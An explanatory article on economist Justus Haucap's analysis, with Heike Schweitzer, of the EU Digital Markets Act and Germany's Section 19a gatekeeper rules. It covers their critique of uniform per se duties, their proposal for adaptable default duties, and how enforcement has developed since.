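# Justus Haucap on the EU Digital Markets Act and German gatekeeper regulation

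## Who is Justus Haucap, and what do the two laws do?

Justus Haucap (born 1969) is a German economist who specialises in competition and regulation. He directs the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE) and once chaired the Monopolies Commission, an expert body that advises the German government. Part of his public work concerns the power of large digital companies such as Google, Amazon and Apple, and two laws that set special rules for them. Since January 2021, Section 19a of the German Competition Act (GWB) has let Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibit listed kinds of conduct by a handful of very large digital firms. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU regulation that the European Commission proposed in December 2020 and the EU's legislators adopted in 2022.

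Haucap's fullest text on the two laws is a policy paper from May 2021, written with the lawyer Heike Schweitzer. In *Die Fesselung der Tech-Giganten* ("The shackling of the tech giants"), Haucap and Schweitzer (2021) compared Section 19a, the new German provision, with the Commission's draft of the DMA. The Bundeskartellamt had not yet designated any company under Section 19a, and Parliament and the member states could still change the DMA, so the paper is a forecast about the German law and a critique of an early version of the European one.

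### Career and outlook

Haucap learned about regulation partly by working at the New Zealand Treasury from 1997 to 1999. His main responsibilities there included telecommunications, post and basic questions of competition policy, according to DICE's *Curriculum Vitae* for him. He then held chairs in economic policy at Bochum and Erlangen-Nuremberg, and has directed DICE, in Düsseldorf, since August 2009.

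Haucap sat on the Monopolies Commission from 2006 to 2014 and chaired it from 2008 to 2012. The law requires the commission to report every two years on business concentration in Germany and on how the authorities applied competition law in closed cases, so part of his job was to review the Bundeskartellamt's work. Since August 2025 he has belonged to a group of academics who advise the economics minister, Katherina Reiche. He has hosted the competition podcast *Bei Anruf Wettbewerb* with the lawyer Rupprecht Podszun since 2021, and he writes a regular column for the newspaper *Rheinische Post*. Since 2013 he has been a partner in Düsseldorf Competition Economics, a consultancy formerly named DICE Consult.

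Haucap's remarks at a conference in Berlin on 11 June 2025, the first anniversary of Schweitzer's death, show his general outlook. The host was the Stiftung Marktwirtschaft, a pro-market foundation whose academic council, the Kronberger Kreis, includes Haucap. The foundation's conference report, *Wettbewerb als geniales Entmachtungsinstrument* (König, 2025), quotes him as saying that competition "is actually quite a good industrial policy". He was sceptical of the recent enthusiasm for subsidies and state intervention. European companies used to become competitive, he argued, because governments deepened the single market and removed internal trade barriers. Now politicians were instead discussing looser merger control, which would let firms grow by buying one another.

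Haucap presented much of this criticism as a guess about what Schweitzer would have thought. He thought she would not have supported the change of course, because it amounts to promoting size through lenient regulators after structural reform has failed. König notes that nobody can check this any more. Haucap probably shares the objection, since he raised it himself and it follows from his opening remark, but the report attributes it to him only indirectly.

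The conference title quotes Franz Böhm, a lawyer of the Freiburg School, who saw competition as a way to strip the powerful of their power. In that tradition, a liberal economist can be wary of state intervention and still want firm rules against dominant companies, because both positions protect competition. Haucap is close to this tradition, and in 2026 he gave the Franz Böhm Lecture in Freiburg.

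Schweitzer, who wrote the 2021 paper with Haucap, was a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin and had co-written a report on digital competition policy for Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner. Haucap said of her, "She was always the first lawyer I called." At the memorial conference, Andreas Mundt, the president of the Bundeskartellamt, singled out her work on the design of Section 19a, and Thorsten Käseberg of the economics ministry recalled that she had advised on both of the laws the paper compares.

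### Why platforms can spread their power

The economic case for special rules begins with network effects. Bauermeister (2022) distinguishes two kinds in *Section 19a GWB as the German 'Lex GAFA'*, a legal analysis of the German provision. With a direct network effect, a service such as a social network becomes more useful to each user as the total number of users grows. With an indirect network effect, the benefit to one group depends on the size of another. For example, buyers go to an online marketplace because it has many sellers, and sellers go because it has many buyers.

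Either way, a large platform attracts still more users. This is good for users up to a point, because a marketplace with more sellers is more useful to them. It also makes it harder for new platforms to compete, because they must persuade people to join a service that is less useful when few others have joined. Haucap and Schweitzer argue that an established platform can then have an incentive to keep rivals out by abusive means and to extend its power from one market into others.

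They see the greatest risk where a company both runs a platform and sells on it, as Amazon does on its marketplace and Google does in part. Such a company knows what its competitors sell and to whom, and it decides what customers see first. It can rank its own products at the top, use independent sellers' data to choose which profitable niches to enter, or bundle a new service with one that people already use. It can do this without already being strong in the new market, because its strength comes from an adjacent one.

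Data add to the problem. Firms in farming, logistics, finance and many other trades now use data as an input to production. Haucap and Schweitzer ask whether some data could be so important that competition suffers badly without access to them, but they give no general answer.

Traditional competition law handles this kind of power poorly because it assesses one market at a time. According to Bauermeister, the German government reasoned that a digital company can be important because it operates in many markets at once, even if it dominates none of them.

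### From four steps to two

Abuse control is the part of competition law that forbids dominant firms to exploit customers or obstruct rivals. Haucap and Schweitzer break an ordinary case into four steps:

1. The authority defines the relevant market, by asking which products customers regard as close enough substitutes.
2. It establishes how much power the firm has there, from market shares and other features of the market.
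3. If the firm is dominant, the authority assesses the suspected conduct. Does it obstruct competition, or exploit customers or suppliers?
4. If so, the authority imposes a remedy and, where appropriate, a fine.

Each step can be disputed, and the whole process can take years. Haucap and Schweitzer give the example of Google Shopping. The European Commission took seven years to decide whether Google displayed its own shopping service too prominently in search results and put rival comparison sites, such as the German idealo.de, at a disadvantage. They call that almost an eternity in a digital economy, where technologies and business models change quickly.

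The courts account for much of the delay, and one slow case does not prove that the four steps cause it. The German government's review of Section 19a, *Bericht gemäß § 19a Absatz 4 des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), gives the timetable of the Bundeskartellamt's older case against Facebook over its handling of user data. The authority took two years and eleven months to decide, and the whole case, including proceedings in German and European courts, lasted eight years and seven months. German legislators addressed both sources of delay by shortening the authority's procedure and sending appeals under Section 19a straight to the Federal Court of Justice, skipping the regional court that usually hears them first.

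The shortened procedure has two steps. First, the Bundeskartellamt finds that a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets". The company must be active to a significant extent on multi-sided markets or networks, where network effects arise. The Bundestag's *GWB-Digitalisierungsgesetz* (2021), the act that created Section 19a, lists five factors for the authority to weigh: dominance on one or more markets, financial strength and other resources, vertical integration and activity on connected markets, access to data that matter for competition, and importance for other firms' access to suppliers and customers. The authority can make the finding even if the company is not dominant. The finding lasts five years after it becomes final. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta (Facebook's parent) and Microsoft have each received one.

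In the second step the authority can prohibit conduct that falls into one of seven groups:

1. Favouring the company's own offers over those of competitors when it acts as an intermediary, for instance in how it displays them or by preinstalling only its own on a device. This is self-preferencing.
2. Obstructing other firms on markets to which the company controls access, for instance by stopping them from advertising their offers or reaching customers through other channels.
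3. Hindering competitors on a market where the company can expand fast, even if it is not dominant there. Tying one service to the use of another belongs here.
4. Using data it has collected to raise barriers to entry, for instance by making a service conditional on the user's consent to combine data from other services without a sufficient choice.
5. Refusing or hampering interoperability (the ability of different products to work together) or the transfer of data to another provider, and so obstructing competition.
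6. Giving other firms too little information about the scope, quality or success of a service they provide or pay for.
7. Demanding benefits out of proportion to what it gives in return, for instance data or rights that it does not need in order to display another firm's offer.

The third group departs most clearly from the old approach, because it lets the authority act before the company has won the new market. An order in the second step can be quite specific. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* records that in February 2026 the Bundeskartellamt prohibited Amazon's mechanism for controlling the prices of independent sellers on its marketplace.

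The authority does not have to show that the conduct harmed anyone in the particular case. According to Haucap and Schweitzer, it is enough that such conduct typically tends to impede competition or, in some situations, to exploit trading partners. The company's only defence is objective justification, which means proving that it has a legitimate reason for its conduct. The Bundeskartellamt's *Rules for the digital economy* explains that traditional abuse control does not place the burden of proof on companies in this form.

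Haucap and Schweitzer called this change to German law "downright revolutionary" and expected it to make abuse control more effective. They also saw that it could be hard to enforce. If Amazon lists its own product first in a category, an outsider cannot easily tell whether Amazon is favouring itself or the product deserves the place, especially when a self-learning algorithm produces the ranking. Even with a shorter legal test, the authority would still have to examine the algorithm at length.

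Describing the German procedure as two steps also makes it look a little stronger than it is, because neither the finding nor the list makes any conduct illegal by itself. Bauermeister points out that the company becomes liable to fines or damages under Section 19a only when it violates a prohibition order, so a company that stops when the order arrives pays nothing under this provision for its earlier conduct.

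### The DMA's single step

The Commission's draft went further. According to Haucap and Schweitzer, it combined all four steps into one, so that a whole set of duties and bans applies automatically once the Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper. The final Act kept this design. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) gives a gatekeeper six months to comply after the Commission lists one of its services in a designation decision. The rules are therefore ex ante, meaning they apply before anyone has shown harm in the individual case.

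A company can become a gatekeeper only if it provides a core platform service. The Act lists ten types: online intermediation (which includes marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. Haucap and Schweitzer's list for the draft does not include browsers or assistants.

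The company must also meet three criteria. Each is a matter of judgement, but the Act attaches numbers to it, and the Commission presumes that a company which reaches the numbers meets the criterion:

- **Significant impact on the internal market.** The company had a turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also provide the same core platform service in at least three member states.
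- **Important gateway for businesses to reach users.** In the last financial year the service had at least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU.
- **Entrenched and durable position.** The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years. Under the criterion itself, though not the presumption, it is enough that such a position is foreseeable in the near future.

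The 2021 paper discusses the draft's financial thresholds, €6.5 billion in turnover or €65 billion in market value, which were lower than those in the final law. The user thresholds were practically the same. Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, expected about ten platforms to qualify, and Haucap and Schweitzer thought that might be too many for such strict rules.

With these numerical thresholds, the Commission does not have to define a market and measure dominance in it. A company that reaches them must report itself within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days after receiving the complete information to designate it. The company may argue that it is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument without a fuller investigation unless the argument "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. After a market investigation, the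 Commission can also designate a company that falls short of the thresholds but meets the three criteria. In doing so, it considers size, network effects, access to data and how hard users find it to switch. Haucap and Schweitzer noticed that the corresponding test in the draft resembled the first step of Section 19a.

The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* lists seven gatekeepers: the five companies that the Bundeskartellamt has designated, plus Booking and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The DMA's duties cover only the 23 services that the Commission has listed for these companies. Amazon, for example, is a gatekeeper for its marketplace and its advertising business, and the Commission needs a separate decision to add its cloud service. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, reported in October that this decision was in draft. A finding under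 Section 19a opens all of a company's services to possible prohibitions, though the Bundeskartellamt must still choose which conduct to target and justify each order. The DMA instead imposes a fixed set of duties on every gatekeeper, a uniformity that Haucap and Schweitzer criticised in the draft law.

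## Does he prefer fixed rules or case-by-case decisions?

Haucap prefers something between the two. In 2021, he and Schweitzer accepted that the largest platforms need special rules, even rules that apply before anyone has shown harm. But they wanted the authority to fit the rules to each company, and companies to have a chance to justify their conduct. Section 19a came closer to this than the Commission's draft of the DMA, and their main objections to the draft were about these two points.

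Haucap did not start out in favour of special rules. In 2016 he still preferred to rely on ordinary competition law.

### From ordinary competition law to special rules

For a hearing on 13 April 2016, the Bundestag's committee on the digital agenda asked whether competition law was good enough to protect competition among platforms. In *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog für das öffentliche Fachgespräch „Kartellrecht und Plattformen“* ("Statement on the questions for the public hearing 'Competition law and platforms'"), written the day before, Haucap (2016) replied that one could not simply assume the law was inadequate. He saw the fast development of online markets as a reason to rely on competition law, which steps in after a problem has appeared. He thought ex-ante regulation would probably be too hostile to innovation.

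He also doubted that concentration among platforms was always bad. When everyone uses the same platform, network effects are strongest and buyers spend less time searching, so artificially forcing competition can leave people worse off. Network effects also do not always produce a monopoly. For example, there are several competing property portals, price comparison sites and dating sites.

Haucap used five factors from the economists David Evans and Richard Schmalensee to explain why some platform markets are more concentrated than others. Strong network effects and economies of scale increase concentration, while capacity limits, differences between platforms and multi-homing (using several platforms side by side) reduce it. Haucap gave multi-homing the most weight, using eBay as an example. A private seller with a single old lamp can list it only once, and so picks the auction site with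 the most buyers. A professional trader with a full warehouse can sell on eBay, on Amazon and in their own online shop. The same platform can therefore have more power over one group of users than over another. Haucap concluded that authorities should examine each market by these five factors, which amounts to deciding case by case.

He welcomed the Bundeskartellamt's case against Facebook and criticised exclusivity clauses once a platform reaches a certain size. But he thought that neutrality duties, which would forbid a search engine to discriminate between results, would be almost impossible to check, however good they sounded in theory, because search engines exist to rank things, often differently for each user, and their algorithms keep changing. He preferred to make companies clearly label links to their own services. He also warned that excessive duties deter small platforms from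 entering a market and so increase concentration.

Two years later Haucap co-wrote a study that was more favourable to intervention. The German economics ministry commissioned it in January 2018 from him, Schweitzer, the economist Wolfgang Kerber and the lawyer Robert Welker. They published it in German that September, and *Modernizing the Law on Abuse of Market Power in the Digital Age* (Haucap, Kerber and colleagues, 2019) summarised it in English. The ministry wanted to know whether the law made authorities wait too long before they could act against a powerful company.

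Haucap and his co-authors advised against lowering the threshold for intervention for all firms, whether by banning attempts to monopolise a market, as American law does, or by borrowing the merger control test of whether something significantly impedes effective competition. They argued that either change would create legal uncertainty, and that the gaps they had found were small enough to close one at a time.

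Several of these gaps concerned firms that are not dominant:

- **Dependence.** German law already protected small and medium-sized businesses against a firm on which they depend because they have no reasonable alternative, even if that firm does not dominate its market. The study recommended extending this protection to large businesses, which can become dependent too.
- **Intermediation power.** The law recognised the power of sellers and of buyers. The study suggested adding the power of an intermediary, such as a booking portal that hotels need in order to reach guests.
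- **Conglomerates.** A digital company might have a strong position in several markets and dominate none. The authors saw a possible gap here but thought that many questions about this kind of power were still open.

Section 19a later dealt with conglomerates, though Haucap and his co-authors had not proposed it. The Monopolies Commission (Monopolkommission) noted in a statement on the draft law that Section 19a in this form did not come from the expert reports written to prepare the reform, although it combined some of their recommendations.

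### A ban with a way out

The study's boldest proposal concerned tipping, which is when a market with several providers turns into a monopoly or near-monopoly. Network effects alone can cause this, but a company can also encourage it by making it hard for users to switch providers or use several at once. *Dealing with digital dominance*, a commentary on the study by the economic consultancy Oxera, lists flat rates, exclusivity requirements and long cancellation periods as examples. At the time, the Bundeskartellamt could act only if the company was already dominant or had another legally recognised form of market power.

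Haucap and colleagues wanted to let the authority act earlier. They proposed banning platforms from obstructing multi-homing or switching where doing so could help tip the market. The ban would cover platforms with superior market power and those in a tight oligopoly, a market with only a few large providers. They described it as a per se prohibition "open for an objective justification". The authority would not have to show that the obstruction had caused harm, but a company could escape the ban by showing that multi-homing would make its service less efficient.

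They accepted that such a ban would sometimes hit harmless conduct. They thought this the smaller risk because a tipped market is very hard to open up again, while a legislator can easily repeal a ban that turns out to be too strict. This is a good reason to act early, but they were a little optimistic about repeal, which does not bring back a product that a company never launched because of the ban.

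Oxera was more worried about this risk, especially in markets that are unlikely to tip, where extra rules could stop firms from competing hard. Amazon Prime, for example, benefits members by lowering what they pay for individual purchases, but it also gives them less reason to shop elsewhere. To tell whether such a practice is competition or obstruction, Oxera suggested asking whether it pays off only if the company ends up with a monopoly, but admitted that this would not settle every case. It also accepted that a growing newcomer, or a company like Apple that invests heavily in a closed system, may have good reasons to discourage multi-homing.

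So even this per se rule would require a good deal of case-by-case judgment, because someone has to decide whether the market is close to tipping and whether the company's justification is good. The rule would mainly shift more of the burden of proof to the company.

By December 2019 the government had put versions of several of the study's ideas into its draft reform, including those on data access, multi-homing and intermediation power. Haucap supported the reform in a German economic policy journal the following April. He wrote in the abstract of Haucap (2020), in *The Platform Economy*, that digital platforms have intensified competition in many markets, but that the "winner takes all" nature of these markets makes rivals more likely to be shut out. He therefore saw good reasons to strengthen competition law in the way Germany was planning.

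Those plans already included the new category of company that became the basis of Section 19a. This category was in the ministry's draft of January 2020, which *Der Entwurf zur 10. GWB Novelle* (Budzinski, Gaenssle and Stöhr, 2020) examined using economic theory. Haucap had thus moved from relying on ordinary competition law to backing a reform with special rules for the largest platforms, a year before he and Schweitzer compared the German and European rules.

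### The case against uniform duties

Haucap and Schweitzer wrote that per se rules can be justified by the special kind of power that gatekeepers hold and by the need to intervene quickly. Gatekeepers control whether other digital businesses can reach consumers, and therefore whether those businesses can enter a market or innovate. The draft would have made gatekeepers exercise this control according to rules. Haucap and Schweitzer saw this as a kind of competition policy that focuses more on controlling private power than on consumer welfare.

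Haucap and Schweitzer first objected that the draft treated every gatekeeper alike. Amazon earns its money by selling goods and charging commission to the traders on its marketplace, while Google and Facebook earn theirs mainly from advertising. A company that sells goods next to independent traders may be tempted to rank its own products higher, while one that relies on advertising has more reason to gather data about its users. Haucap and Schweitzer argued that different business models cause different competition problems, so there are good reasons to impose different duties.

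The origin of the duties strengthens this objection. According to Haucap and Schweitzer, the Commission took most of them from competition cases, some still open, that it and national authorities had brought against Google, Amazon, Facebook or Apple individually. Under the draft, a remedy designed for one company's app store or marketplace would apply to every gatekeeper that offers the same type of service, whether or not the original problem exists there.

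Uniform duties can still be useful. A ban on self-preferencing places little burden on a company that has no products of its own to prefer. Uniform duties cause problems when a company engages in the banned conduct for different reasons, or with different effects, from those in the original case.

The second objection is that the draft did not allow objective justification as a defence. A gatekeeper could ask the Commission to suspend a duty temporarily if, in exceptional circumstances, compliance would endanger the economic viability of its service. The Commission could also grant exemptions in the public interest. But a company could not argue that its conduct was good for competition. Haucap and Schweitzer acknowledged that excluding this defence would radically shorten proceedings, but they thought it made sense only if the duties were very likely to promote competition in all circumstances,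 or at least never to harm it. They thought the draft's bans would promote competition in some situations, but by no means in all.

### When bundling helps competition

Their example was a platform that integrates a new service or bundles it with an existing one. This usually weakens competition on the platform, but under certain conditions it can strengthen competition between platforms.

Haucap and Schweitzer make this argument in general terms, but a hypothetical case can illustrate it. Suppose two companies sell phones, each with its own app store, and one builds a payment service into its phones. Independent payment apps lose customers on those phones, since most people will use whatever is already there, and this reduces competition on the platform. But the built-in service may also work better and make the phones more attractive, and the other company would then have to improve its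 phones or cut its prices. Customers could gain more from this competition between the two companies than they lose by having fewer payment apps to choose from.

The effect of bundling on competition depends on the market. Haucap and Schweitzer suggested looking at whether the company bundles the new service with a core platform service that it dominates. If a phone maker that bundles its own payment service already sells nearly all phones, there is hardly any competition between phone makers left to strengthen, and most of the effect is harm to independent payment apps. If it sells far fewer phones than its rival, the payment service may let it catch up. The draft's thresholds do not separate these situations, because a service can have 45 million users in the EU and still face a strong competitor.

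Haucap and Schweitzer concluded that nobody can classify such conduct in the abstract as good or bad for competition. They would start from general principles, such as protecting users' freedom to choose and to switch, or preventing a platform from using its superior data to extend its power, and let the authority decide how they apply to each company. They found the same principles in the DMA draft, so they were not asking the Commission to change its aims.

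The example supports the argument that a fixed ban can go wrong, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that would happen, and Haucap and Schweitzer did not offer a real case or an estimate. The frequency matters because hardly any rule is harmless in all circumstances. The 2018 study had used a more forgiving test, which compared the harm from banning too much with the harm from banning too little. By that test, a ban that is occasionally wrong could still be worth having if the alternative takes seven years, as the Google Shopping case did. The best answer to this is that the law could keep the ban for ordinary cases and allow companies a defence in exceptional ones.

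Haucap and Schweitzer's worry that ten or so gatekeepers might be too many follows from these objections. When a uniform rule covers more companies, their businesses differ more, so the rule will fit badly more often. Regulating more companies would do less damage if duties were tailored and companies could raise a defence.

### What fixed rules do better

The best argument for the Commission's approach is that any chance to claim an exception lets gatekeepers delay enforcement. A gatekeeper can afford excellent lawyers and earns money for as long as the disputed conduct continues, so if it is allowed to justify that conduct, it will try even when its case is weak. The authority must then study the market, answer the company's experts and defend its decision in court, which is much of what made the old procedure slow. Haucap and Schweitzer acknowledged part of this problem. They conceded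 that time might be lost under Section 19a while the Bundeskartellamt works out tailored duties, and they suggested a compromise with fixed deadlines.

In 2016 Haucap saw the speed of digital markets as a reason to avoid ex-ante rules, because a rule might block products that nobody had thought of yet. In 2021 he and Schweitzer saw it as a reason to intervene sooner, because a slow decision may come after the market has moved on. Both arguments can be true, since fast change makes mistaken rules and slow decisions more harmful. A rule that applies at once but leaves room for exceptions is a reasonable response to both problems, provided that deciding on the exceptions does not take years.

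Fixed rules are also more predictable. A trader can read the list of duties and know what a marketplace may not do, but under Section 19a the trader has to wait for the Bundeskartellamt to issue an order. Haucap has reason to care about this, since legal uncertainty was one reason he and his co-authors rejected a lower threshold for everyone in 2018.

But a fixed rule is predictable only if its wording is clear, and the case for one is strongest where a breach is easy to see. Haucap and Schweitzer regarded some of the draft's duties as largely self-explanatory. For example, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from its core platform service with data from its other services unless users have been given a choice and have consented. An outsider can check fairly easily whether the company asked. A ban on self-preferencing, like the neutrality duties that Haucap doubted in 2016, is much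 harder to check, even as a per se rule.

### Why not leave it to ordinary competition law?

Opponents of any ex-ante rules for platforms can draw on Haucap's earlier statement. They can argue that such rules discourage innovation, that large platforms are often large because people benefit from their size, and that ordinary competition law can deal with real abuses when they occur. They can add, as Oxera did about the 2018 proposals, that authorities may mistake vigorous competition for abuse.

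The bundling example gives these critics some support, since a uniform ban could wrongly prevent the conduct it describes. But it is a better argument for allowing the company a defence than for having no special rules. Ordinary competition law would allow the hypothetical payment service if it helped competition, but it would also let a dominant company continue harmful conduct until a long case ended. By then independent providers might have given up, and if the market had tipped, a fine would not bring them back. Haucap and his co-authors made this point about tipping in 2018, and it is the main thing his 2016 statement leaves out.

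The two positions are also closer than they first appear. In 2016 the committee had asked about platforms in general, and Haucap noted that these included an auction site for racing pigeons and a site where patients get a second opinion on their dentist's plans. Heavy duties would make no sense for such businesses. Even then he wanted some duties to apply only above a certain size. By 2021 he was writing about a handful of companies, and he still wanted to keep the group small. He still worried about harming innovation and small competitors, but he now thought that narrow rules with a defence could address this risk.

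This puts Haucap nearer to the supporters of the DMA than to those who would do without it. He and Schweitzer agreed with the draft's aims, accepted that a company could face duties without proof of harm, and wanted the company to have to prove that it deserved an exception. They preferred the draft's enforcement rules to those in Section 19a because they were more detailed and included wide powers for the Commission to inspect gatekeepers' data and algorithms with the help of outside experts.

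## What did he want changed, and what has happened since?

Haucap and Schweitzer asked the EU's legislators for three changes to the draft DMA. They wanted the law to state that it serves competition policy, to let companies apply to have their duties adapted, and to let businesses or users harmed by a breach sue in national courts (private enforcement). The legislators rejected the statement about aims and adopted only a weak form of adaptation. They left room for lawsuits, which German law later made easier.

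### Default rules with a deadline

The idea of adapted duties was a compromise between the DMA's fixed list and the tailored orders of Section 19a. Haucap and Schweitzer would have kept the list but treated each duty on it as a default, which applies unless the Commission approves a different version for a particular company. The procedure would work roughly like this:

1. The Commission designates a gatekeeper, and the listed duties become its default rules.
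2. The gatekeeper asks the Commission to adapt a duty and explains why the standard version does not suit its service.
3. The two sides discuss the request within a fixed period.
4. If the Commission approves a different version in time, that version applies. Otherwise the default binds.

The paper gives two accounts of when the defaults take effect. In its comparison of the two laws, they apply only when the period ends. In its recommendations to legislators, they apply immediately, and an exception takes effect only when the Commission grants it. The recommendations are stricter because they leave the company no period without duties.

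Both versions give the gatekeeper a reason to cooperate. A company profits from delay in an ordinary abuse case, but under the compromise, stalling would leave it with the standard duty. It also knows far more about its service than the Commission does, so it would want to hand over its data quickly and suggest a workable rule. The company would bear the burden of proof, so the standard duty would stay if the evidence was inconclusive.

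If a default rule barred the hypothetical phone maker from building its own payment service into its phones, the company would have to show, perhaps with sales data, that the built-in service helps it compete with a larger rival. If it failed, it would have to separate the two products. Under Section 19a it would also have to prove its justification, but it could keep bundling them until the Bundeskartellamt issued an order.

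The incentive depends on how clear the default is. A company that can read a vague duty in its own favour has little reason to ask for an adaptation, because asking suggests that its current conduct falls short. If the Commission is slow, a harmless service would also stay banned in the meantime. Haucap and Schweitzer did not say how long the period should be.

### Fairness as protection from private power

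The draft DMA's stated aim was "contestable and fair" markets, and it described this aim as complementary to competition law but different from it. Because the duties apply without proof of harm in each case, some commentators took the DMA for a consumer protection law or a law against unfair trading practices.

Haucap and Schweitzer disagreed. They argued that dropping the individual assessment changes the method of enforcement, but the purpose is still to protect competition. Most of the duties protect the competition that remains between platforms, among the sellers on a platform, or in neighbouring markets.

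"Fairness" is harder to define, because it could also mean that traders deserve a larger share of a platform's profits. Haucap and Schweitzer defined it more narrowly as competition on the merits, undistorted by arbitrary use of power, together with a ban on using power to exploit trading partners. On this reading, a marketplace acts unfairly if it ranks a better product lower to favour its own rival product, but not just because a trader earns less than they had hoped.

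They wanted this reading in the law to guide the Commission in spelling out the vaguer duties and to limit its power to add new ones. Only a substantial and concrete danger to competition, or in some cases a danger of exploitation, could justify such far-reaching rules.

The final Act kept the distinction Haucap and Schweitzer wanted to remove. Recital 11 describes the DMA's objective as complementary to, but different from, protecting undistorted competition. The recitals do, however, define contestability and unfairness. They describe contestability as the ability of rivals to overcome barriers and challenge the gatekeeper on the merits, which is close to what Haucap and Schweitzer had in mind. They define unfairness as an imbalance between business users' rights and obligations that gives the gatekeeper a disproportionate advantage, which covers exploitation but has less to do with competition.

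In its April 2026 review, the German government argued that Germany still needs Section 19a, partly because the DMA has a different aim, and called the German provision fast-track competition law. It also cited Section 19a's greater flexibility. The first argument would have been harder to make if the legislators had followed Haucap and Schweitzer.

### What became of adaptable duties

The DMA's duties are in Articles 5, 6 and 7. Under Article 8, the Commission can specify what a particular gatekeeper must do to comply with a duty in Article 6 or 7. It can start this procedure itself or at the gatekeeper's request, though it may refuse a request. It then has six months to finish.

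Like the compromise, specification deals with one company at a time and has a deadline. But it settles only how the company must comply, while Haucap and Schweitzer also wanted to settle whether the company deserved an exception. When the European Commission (2026) specified two of Google's duties, it noted that Google had already been obliged to comply with them since 7 March 2024.

The final Act's exceptions are narrow. Article 9, like the draft, allows an obligation to be suspended where compliance would endanger economic viability, and Article 10 allows exemptions only for public health and public security. Neither lets a company argue that its conduct is good for competition.

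A few duties include their own limited defence. For example, a gatekeeper that must open its operating system to other companies' apps or devices may take strictly necessary and proportionate steps to protect the system's integrity, if it can justify them. The gatekeeper bears the burden of proof, as Haucap and Schweitzer wanted, but it can rely on far fewer reasons than they would have accepted.

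The Commission can also impose only some of the duties on a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but will foreseeably gain one. It had never done so by April 2026, according to its first review of the law, the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026).

According to the same review, no gatekeeper had ever requested a specification, despite complaints that the duties were unclear. This is weak evidence against the idea that companies would cooperate to get a better rule, because the procedure offers guidance but no exceptions, so a company gains little by asking.

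Gatekeepers mostly adapt through informal talks with the European Commission, which calls these talks the backbone of enforcement. After such talks, Alphabet stopped requiring people to sign up for Gmail to use Android, YouTube or Google Play. The talks avoid a formal case, but respondents to the review complained that outsiders could not see enough of them.

The Commission has started specification proceedings itself. In March 2025 it adopted two decisions on how Apple must let other companies' devices, such as smartwatches, work with the iPhone. On 27 January 2026 it opened a procedure on the search data that Google must share with competing search engines and adopted the final decision on 16 July, as the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* records. The Commission met the deadline, but Google appealed and warned of irreversible harm, according to Euronews' *Google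 appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

### Lawsuits by businesses and users

In 2021, the prospects for private lawsuits under the DMA looked poor. Sections 33 and 33a of the GWB let people seek injunctions and damages for breaches of EU competition law or of an order by the Bundeskartellamt, but did not mention the DMA. General tort law might have filled the gap. Haucap and Schweitzer saw a further obstacle for the vaguer duties in Article 6, which the Commission seemed to have to specify before a court could apply them. They therefore asked for a clear statement that private parties could enforce the rules in national courts.

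The final Act has no general provision that plainly grants a right to sue. However, Article 39 presupposes DMA cases in national courts, since it regulates how those courts and the Commission cooperate in them, and Article 42 allows representative actions on behalf of consumers. Germany's reform of November 2023 was more explicit, extending Sections 33 and 33a to breaches of Articles 5, 6 and 7 of the DMA. It also let the Bundeskartellamt investigate possible breaches, although only the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision.

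By April 2026 the Commission knew of close to ten DMA lawsuits, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland. The email provider 1&1 Mail & Media won one in August 2025, when the Regional Court of Mainz ordered Alphabet to stop requiring Gmail when users set up an Android phone. That case concerned Article 5, whose duties Haucap and Schweitzer had considered largely self-explanatory.

A lawsuit in Paris is a better test of their worry about Article 6. Liligo, a French travel comparison site, sued Alphabet in October 2025 under the ban on self-preferencing, seeking damages and an immediate end to the practice. In the Commission's view, businesses can rely on any duty that is sufficiently clear and precise. Alphabet objects that parallel lawsuits could lead to different rules in different countries. Article 39 reduces this risk, because a national court may not contradict a Commission decision.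 For the same reason, the Commission's later decision against Google should help claimants like Liligo.

### Does tailoring cost time?

Haucap and Schweitzer thought the Bundeskartellamt might lose time on tailored duties. According to the Bundesregierung, the office needed less than 15 months on average for its five findings of paramount significance. The conduct cases it had completed by April 2026 took two years and two months on average.

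The Commission's contested cases under the DMA have not been clearly faster. It opened the following four investigations on 25 March 2024:

| Company and conduct | Decision | Time taken | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: stopping app developers from directing users to cheaper offers | April 2025 | 13 months | €500 million |
| Meta: making users consent to data combination or pay | April 2025 | 13 months | €200 million |
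| Google: favouring its own services in search results | July 2026 | 28 months | €460 million |
| Google: restricting how developers on Google Play direct users to other offers | July 2026 | 28 months | €430 million |

Apple and Meta appealed against their fines. Investigations take about twice as long as the 12-month target, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes first Digital Markets Act review*.

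The Meta case casts some doubt on the view that the duties in Article 5 are self-explanatory. Meta let people choose between personalised advertising and a paid subscription without ads, and could say that it had asked for consent. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) explains that the Commission found this insufficient because users had no equivalent service that used less of their data. The investigation took a year, although Haucap and Schweitzer had used this duty as an example of clarity.

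The German averages also make Section 19a look somewhat faster than it is. They leave out the time for the initial finding in each conduct case, and in all three completed cases Alphabet made or promised improvements, so the authority did not have to defend a ban in court. The biggest difference is that companies must comply with the DMA before any case starts, while under Section 19a they can wait for an order. The DMA's duties have bound the first gatekeepers since March 2024, and several companies changed their services without a fine. Meta, for example, began to offer Messenger and Marketplace without a Facebook account.

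The German authority can act on a problem specific to one market. Google used to license Maps, its app store and its voice assistant to carmakers only as a bundle. In April 2025 it committed to offering them separately. The German government says this improved competition just before the market would have tipped, though nobody can prove that it would have. This is the kind of bundling case that Haucap and Schweitzer wanted an authority to judge by its circumstances.

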